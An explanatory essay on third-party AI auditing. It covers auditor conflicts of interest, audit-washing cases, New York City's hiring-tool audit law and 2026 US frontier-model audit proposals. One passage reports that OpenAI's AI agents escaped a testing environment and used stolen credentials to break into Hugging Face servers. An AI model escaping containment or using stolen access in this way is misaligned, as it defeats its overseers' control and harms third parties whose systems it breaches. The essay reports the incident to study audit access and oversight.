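Duflo and colleagues believe all third-party audit markets have the same conflict of interest, but caution that their results may not apply to other industries. An AI version of the scheme would work best where a second auditor can repeat the first one's measurement. Another team could rerun the 3,000 loan applications, or recalculate how often the hiring tool selects men and women. Rechecking would work less well for METR's judgement of Anthropic's models, because a second group of experts could disagree without either group being dishonest.

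Random assignment also needs a good supply of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and each needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it is expensive to get to know a client. These would suit audits of frontier developers, though they would also give the auditor more time to become attached to the developer.

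The plants in Gujarat also had reason to fear an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or ordered the plant's utilities cut off in more than 70% of cases. For plants just above the limit, it did so in less than 10%, which probably explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. A developer that commissions a voluntary audit faces no comparable threat, so honest reports on its models might inform the public without changing what the developer does.

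Even though audits were compulsory, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no report in a given year. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among them. If AI audits were voluntary, the least careful developers could legally skip them.

The experiment therefore applies more directly to hiring tools and loan programs than to frontier models. There are many hiring and loan products, auditors can measure their error and selection rates twice, and more people are qualified to do it.

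### Enron and the oversight of auditors

Financial regulators let companies keep paying their auditors and tried to limit the effects. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work. It approved accounts that hid large debts in partnerships connected to the company. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

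One honest report could have put more than $50 million a year of Andersen's fees at risk, over half of it for work unrelated to the audit, though the fees don't prove that Andersen sold its opinion.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the board that inspects audit firms and stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of independent directors, and made the partner in charge of each audit step aside after five years. Congress didn't require companies to change audit firms, although three former chairmen of the SEC had testified in favour of this, and companies still pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted in any country that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

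Some evidence suggests that inspection works. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of which had auditors in countries that refused to admit the board's inspectors. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. The countries also differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide.

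Two decades of public oversight have not made thorough audits routine. The board's inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. These figures overstate the general rate because inspectors pick many audits that look risky. An audit with too little evidence may still have reached the right answer.

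The overseers can also be compromised. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG, some of whom had come from the board, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case in 2019. In the formula above, re-checks lose their value when the auditor knows which reports they will cover.

Andersen's collapse also left only four very large accounting firms, so a penalty that destroyed another would leave many companies with little choice of auditor. Losing an auditor would be a bigger problem in AI, which has even fewer specialists.

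### Audit-washing: HireVue and pymetrics

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu compare audit-washing to "greenwashing", in which a company makes cosmetic changes to look environmentally responsible. In both, the company "can claim credit without doing the work". A company can do this even with an accurate audit if it claims more than the auditor found.

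HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' recorded interviews. It hired ORCAA, an auditing firm run by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician well known for criticising harmful algorithms. In January 2021, HireVue announced that ORCAA had concluded that the software's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and wrote in *Fast Company* that it didn't support such a broad conclusion. ORCAA had examined one narrow use, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. It had not examined the analysis of applicants' faces, which had drawn much of the criticism and which HireVue was dropping. According to the German Marshall Fund paper, anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a nondisclosure agreement first.

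HireVue has a reasonable defence. No law required the audit, the company chose an auditor with a reputation to lose, and it let outsiders read the report when many companies would not have. ORCAA may also have done careful work within its scope. The fault lay in the announcement, which suggested that the audit had found more than it did, and in the agreement, which made that difference hard to discuss.

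The case of pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games, is less clear-cut. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes an audit by researchers at Northeastern University. The company paid the university roughly $100,000, gave the researchers its source code, and agreed to let them publish their findings. Several pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper.

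The researchers mainly checked whether the software enforced the company's own fairness rule. Under this "four-fifths" rule, which comes from US employment guidelines, the selection rate for the group a tool selects least often should be at least 80% of the rate for the group it selects most often. The software passed, but so would a tool that chose applicants by lottery, apart from chance variation. The researchers didn't test whether people who did well at the games also did well at the job.

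Critics see the money and the shared authorship as a conflict of interest. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) compares company-funded evaluation of AI with manufacturer-funded medical research, which has long caused concern. In the audit's defence, somebody has to pay for the work, and an unpaid outsider would not have seen the code. The audit paper also discloses who paid and what the researchers tested, so readers can judge the conflict themselves.

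Both companies paid for their audits, but the pymetrics audit was more trustworthy because anyone could read its methods and limits. An employer would still be audit-washing if it cited the audit as evidence that the games pick good workers.

Auditors sometimes criticize the companies that pay them. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the final report, published in 2020, called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The auditors could publish their findings but couldn't make Facebook act on them, and the company said it wouldn't make every change they wanted. By contrast, Google once submitted an outside privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services during the same period. The assessor had measured Google against the company's own goals.

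### Who is competent

An honest auditor may still lack the skill to find a fault. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, was the first broad survey of the field. They listed 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was directly relevant to algorithm audits, surveyed 152 people anonymously and interviewed ten industry leaders. They found the practice so poorly defined that outsiders could hardly verify a claim that a product "has been audited". They recommended compulsory audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, a role for the people a system might harm, and possibly accreditation of auditors.

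At about the same time, Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, estimated that there were only 10 to 20 reputable auditing firms, according to the German Marshall Fund paper. The two counts measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that many people worked in the area without offering audits that an expert would trust. Both counts predate most work on today's frontier models.

NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) lists shortages of data, computing power and money, and commenters told the agency that there weren't enough qualified people, especially for work that combines technical and social questions. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because a role that no auditor understands can't be audited. For a frontier model, many of those experts already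 work for developers. Some auditors will have worked for a developer or will hope to, and either could make them more lenient.

### Whether staff can speak to the auditor

A competent auditor also depends on people inside the company. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to staff. A dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely staff can talk.

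In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Citing the *New York Times*, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote in a September letter that OpenAI dictated the terms of the audit, provided data on only one week of the operation and limited other access. If so, even a capable and honest auditor could not have established how far the operation went.

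About a month after METR's report, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact and that he and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident.

OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. It has not given details, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

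The three researchers describe the firings differently. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, which he says was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three deny leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press and say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

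The letter also expresses fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies abandoning its safety commitment.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may be unable to explain its reasons without revealing more secrets. But the effect on later audits depends partly on what the remaining staff believe. An engineer who thinks Korbak lost his job for talking to METR will probably say less to the next auditor, even if the belief is false. A written agreement on what staff may tell an auditor, made before the audit starts, would protect both the engineer and the company's secrets.

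### Accreditation, disclosure and liability

Accreditation is the most popular remedy. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* records calls for it from people who commented on the agency's inquiry, and Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods and independent review of auditors' work. Such rules would help with competence but may do little for honesty. In Gujarat, auditors falsified readings even though they held certificates and risked losing them. Accreditation seems likely to keep auditors honest only if someone also re-checks their work.

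Firms that argue for accreditation often sell accredited audits, as Desai's does, so a rule requiring such audits would bring them customers. Their argument may still be right, but their financial interest is a reason to ask whom the qualifications would exclude. Two researchers with no licence to audit carried out the Gender Shades audit, and a strict scheme could give work like theirs less weight than a certificate from a paid firm.

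Desai also recommends that auditors disclose their commercial relationships before they start. She complains that the White House accord AI companies signed in September 2026 calls for independent assessments but does not specify what independence requires. Disclosure takes little effort, and readers would have learned from it that Andersen earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. However, it does not remove the conflict of interest, and it helps only readers who can turn to a different auditor or discount the report.

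Liability raises F, the cost of a false report in the formula. NTIA suggests that auditors may need to be exposed to liability while researchers are protected from it. The German Marshall Fund paper warns that without clear standards, fear of lawsuits could make auditors so cautious that their work becomes useless. Keeping to yes-or-no questions, as ForHumanity advised, would reduce that risk.

### Taking the choice away from the company

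The Federation of American Scientists' proposal comes closest to the Gujarat reform. It would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit and oversee AI auditors and assign them to audits. Fees from participating companies would pay for the work. A developer could no longer dismiss an auditor for a harsh report, and an auditor would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency.

The fees would be "opt-in", which is the proposal's main weakness. A developer that expected a bad result could decline to join, unless customers, insurers or the law gave it a reason to take part. The proposal also says that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, and it concludes that private auditors should do the testing under government oversight. But a clearinghouse that answers to the government could come under the same political pressure,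 and it would decide who audits whom.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would instead give a pooled fund to an independent non-profit advised by industry and civil society. Assessors would need good security and a record of red-teaming. This arrangement would reduce political control and could ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money. It would weaken the conflict of interest but not remove it, because the non-profit would still depend on companies to refill the fund. Longer funding commitments would help, because a company couldn't withdraw its money in response to one report.

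Both plans cost money. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, mainly from cleaner air and water. No such estimate exists for AI, where an audit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and the harm prevented is harder to value. Desai warns that small developers might be unable to afford the process and suggests matching its demands to the risk. For a simple hiring tool, a standard calculation with occasional re-checks might be enough.

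A neutrally chosen auditor may still look for the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". In Gujarat, the law had already listed the pollutants to measure. An AI clearinghouse would have to write its own list of what to assess, and developers would have strong reason to lobby over it.

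A different approach is to place auditors inside the company for long periods. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators should have about the same access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. This would give auditors more information, but it could make capture worse. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would limit this, but new ones would need training.

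Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the published findings, but couldn't remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that any right to redact defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial in practice. Some redaction is hard to avoid if a report describes how to get around a safeguard. A neutral person could decide each disputed case, and the auditor could state publicly how much the company removed and whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

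## New York City's audit law for hiring software

HireVue and pymetrics commissioned their audits voluntarily, but New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 5, 2023, forbids employers to use some hiring software without a recent independent "bias audit". *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) notes that this was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial systems.

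The law is a test of the whole argument for earned trust, especially its fifth premise, that people can read an audit's results correctly and that failing one has consequences. Employers must publish their audit results. In theory, job applicants will then avoid biased tools, while bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits will push employers toward fairer ones.

### Whom the law covers and what it requires

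The law applies to any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces it, defined "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a manager's. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) traces the narrow definition to industry lobbying.

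Suppose two supermarkets in the city use the same hiring tool. One gives the tool's score more weight than anything else, and the other gives slightly more weight to an interview. Only the first needs an audit, even though the tool may score applicants the same way at both. Each supermarket decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a covered employer must have had an independent auditor examine the tool within the past year, must publish a summary of the results, and must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for a different process,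 but the employer has to provide one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it.

The developer has no duties under the law, mainly because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. Employers that violate it face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. An employer with one violation a day could owe at most $547,500 a year.

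### The impact ratio

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.28/0.40, or 0.70. This ratio doesn't prove bias, because with so few applicants, a tool that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

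When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The auditor reports ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The law sets no pass mark, so a supermarket that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied and may keep using the tool. Under the federal four-fifths guideline, which pymetrics used, agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", so a tool could be lawful at 0.70 or unlawful at 0.85. The city's law doesn't mention the guideline, but the ratio it makes employers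 publish would be useful to an applicant's lawyer.

The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy, and it is only one of several fairness measures that can conflict. The law doesn't require ratios for age, disability, pregnancy or religion. In 2023, the EEOC settled its first case about biased hiring software, over a system that automatically rejected older applicants. The audit required by the New York law wouldn't have tested for age bias.

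Using the median can also hide differences among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. But if the supermarket interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, it interviews 5% of the women and 15% of the men, a ratio of 0.33.

### How many employers published audits

Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as job applicants might. The students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

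These numbers are low, but they don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor or be keeping its audit private. It may also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or sent its notice by email. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but can't calculate a compliance rate, because outsiders don't know which employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

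The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may differ for jobs such as cashier. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

The study is more conclusive about whether applicants can use the information. The students had training, but they often failed to find the documents even after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits qualified as audits under the law. Several employers had posted the same report, so there were 13 different reports, and none explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

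### What the published audits contain

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 reports were below 0.8. The tools may really have treated groups this similarly, but Wright and colleagues suspect that employers were more likely to publish good results. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths guideline.

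An employer may have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit result. Suppose it thinks publishing would create a 5% chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $50,000. If the fine for not publishing is $547,500, withholding the result is cheaper as long as the employer thinks its chance of being fined is below about 9%.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer, and by November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of these audits. Most of the apparent conflict with the earlier study could come from how the two teams counted. The 13 earlier reports had about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio.

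Missing data is a bigger problem than the choice of what to count. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several, these applicants outnumbered those with recorded details. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 36/120, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If the tool selected all 20 instead, the ratio would rise to about 1.17.

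Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the impact ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could make the calculation might actually have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

When an employer has too little data on real applicants, the city allows an audit to use "test data" instead, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit didn't measure how the tool treats people. An employer can also use an audit that pools data from several companies, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

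Employers and vendors still made strong claims about these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor gave tools "passed" verdicts even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had given a failing verdict. News coverage had encouraged the same misreading when the law took effect. One outlet reported that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

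### What auditors said about the work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, including auditors, between July 2023 and January 2024. They had sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined, so the interviewees' views may not be typical. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but didn't think it had created effective audits.

The auditors' most common difficulty was getting access to data. The law requires employers to have their software audited, but the software vendor often holds the data and has no duties under the law. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data. Others said confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers hindered access. Some clients didn't record applicants' ethnicity or gender and concluded that their tools therefore couldn't be biased. The rules forbid auditors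 to guess these details, but interviewees said some auditors still inferred them from applicants' names. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were men.

Auditors also had considerable freedom to choose the data. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that an audit may leave out particular periods as long as the report discloses this. A careful reader could then spot the omission but couldn't calculate its effect on the results.

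The law requires auditors to be independent but doesn't require them to have any qualifications. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and considered that independent. Several auditors already worked for the clients they audited, and some found that advising companies on responsible AI paid better than auditing them. These arrangements create the conflict of interest that usually arises when a company pays its auditor, and the city has no body to inspect these auditors like the one that inspects financial auditors.

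### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement system "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline were misrouted and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. They were writing for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement.

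DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. DCWP had a formal procedure for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it had largely used neither.

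The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

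The lack of evidence is a weak defence because most of the test complaints were misdirected. Applicants also can't complain about a tool they don't know exists, and the employers least likely to tell them are those that ignore the law. It is unclear how much more DCWP could do on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller believes the law allows proactive enforcement.

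WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) said Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

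### The case for the law

An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to the first pancake in a batch, which usually comes out badly but improves the next ones. The comparison has some merit, because the law created customers for a service that few companies had bought before. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit organisations in the published reports. The law also gave auditors a common task for developing their methods, and Lam and colleagues wrote their audit criteria for this law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to help employers comply, and the problems they found in the law's approach.

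The law has also produced some public data. Gerchick and colleagues have released the results of all 116 audits as a dataset. Critics could identify the faults in these audits only because employers had to publish them. Audits covered by a nondisclosure agreement, such as HireVue's, are much harder to criticise.

Wright and colleagues are critical of the law, but they think its most promising effect is to make employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them that it had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients had started to discuss responsible AI because of the audits. But nobody knows whether discrimination has fallen. An employer that gives up a biased tool may return to recruiters who are more biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit recruiters.

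### Which faults another law could avoid

Several of the law's faults come from how the city wrote it. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Both supermarkets would then need an audit. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, so the agency could find violations without waiting for complaints. They also want a public archive of audits, because employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. A better metric would use the employer's own cut-off score and cover age and disability. A state or national government could also place duties on developers, which a city can't easily do. Later state laws differ on some of these points.

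Other problems would probably affect any audit law. Applicants can decline to state their race or sex, so some data will always be missing, although auditors can report how much this might change the results. Any law that makes companies publish unfavourable findings also gives them a reason to avoid producing or releasing such findings. Lawmakers could promise not to use published audits against the companies, but that would remove one of the consequences that the fifth premise requires.

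A New York employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 without breaking this law. With a pass mark, an employer whose tool failed would have to repair it or stop using it. Employers would then have more reason to want a convenient sample, or a lenient auditor like those who passed polluting plants in Gujarat, so a pass mark would need much stronger checks on auditors than the city has now.

Even a clear and honest report may not help applicants much. A woman who reads that a supermarket's tool has an impact ratio of 0.70 for women can't tell whether the store's managers would treat her better than the tool does. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers publish figures for human review as well and let every applicant choose it. Without that choice, applicants can only accept the tool or apply elsewhere.

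## AI audits in US federal and state policy

New York City's audit law covers hiring software, but the main audit rules that other US officials and lawmakers adopted or proposed in 2026 cover frontier models and catastrophic risks. The 2026 rules differ in what the auditor checks, who may audit, what access the auditor gets, what the public can read, and what happens to a company that fails.

### What became of NTIA's call for audits

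NTIA's call for independent evaluations of high-risk systems had little effect. President Trump revoked the executive order behind several of the agency's recommendations on January 20, 2025, and Congress never enacted a general audit requirement. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test their own "high-impact" AI systems before use and have someone outside the development team review them. That reviewer can work for the same agency, and the instruction doesn't bind private companies. No federal law specifically requires an outside AI audit of a supermarket's hiring tool or a bank's loan program, though laws against discrimination apply to both.

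The federal government has shifted its attention to frontier models. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test major new models before and after release. In June 2025, the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in May 2026 the center reached new testing agreements with developers. Government staff do this testing, but each company has to agree to the terms, and no law makes a model's release depend on the results.

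### A secret framework for testing

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order allows companies to give the government certain frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. The order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

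Officials had 60 days to write a framework defining which models qualify and how the reviews work. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials went through a draft with companies on August 4 but had no plans to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't find out what the testers look for, how much of a model they see or what counts as a bad result.

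The order sets no penalty for developers that don't participate, but the government has other powers. In June, it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on their security before letting them return. Developers would probably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer their next model. In August, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and four Democratic colleagues complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

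In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security reasons, but argued that the standards, requirements and structure should be public. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller developers, and that Congress can't sensibly turn it into law without seeing it. Secrecy is easier to defend for the test questions, because developers could train a model to answer them, than for the rules about who gets tested and what happens after the tests.

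### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

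This structure resembles the one for auditing company accounts, but it has no public board to inspect the auditors and no equivalent of accounting rules. The outside auditor tests whether the company's controls work, but the company designs them, so modest controls that work as intended could pass. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into or otherwise access technical systems in unintended ways. This aim is more definite, because a single confirmed break-in would show that a company had failed to meet it.

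Desai notes that the accord doesn't define the auditor's qualifications, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing it. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of later laws. A company that falsely advertised its compliance might face a deception case like the one against Workado, but only if a regulator found out.

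### Two audits in one bill

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on July 23. It would create two kinds of audit. One is mostly claim validation, and the other is an audit against outside criteria.

The first would apply to "large" frontier developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each company would publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed the framework. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework, so a company couldn't pass by committing to nothing. The auditor would need technical expertise in frontier safety but not a licence. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other,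 and the fee couldn't depend on the result.

"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department would license. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework and practices were good enough, both for released models and for those used only inside the company, and would report at least every six months.

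The bill defines "good enough" as mitigation that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition does not cover discrimination by a biased hiring tool.

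A verifier could apply the test by comparing expected values. If it values a model's benefits at $200 billion and estimates a 1% chance that the model will cause $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion and the model passes. A second verifier who estimates a 3% chance gets $300 billion and fails the model. Both could be competent and honest, since there are no settled methods for estimating such chances. The first premise of the argument for earned trust is therefore still a problem, because the bill names a criterion without making it precise. To address this, the bill would have each verifier submit its methods to the Commerce Department, which would license only verifiers whose methods it found adequate.

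Both kinds of auditor would be entitled to access the records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for their work. Developers could require them to work on site and maintain confidentiality, and a verifier would have to report any material limit on its access. This is more access than most outside auditors of frontier models have had, though developers and auditors could still disagree about whether an auditor needs the model's weights.

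The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, as polluting plants in Gujarat once did. The department could order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings, much like Gujarat's re-checks, except that officials would decide when to order one. A verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so its main risk would be losing its licence.

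Failing the first audit could lead to fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, because a developer that broke its own framework would violate the act. One violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, about 22% of annual revenue for a company that had only just become "very large". The consequences of failing the second audit are less certain. The developer would have to tell the verifier what it planned to do about each recommended correction, and the verifier would say whether the plan was adequate, but the bill leaves later regulations to specify when corrections are compulsory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have at most 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

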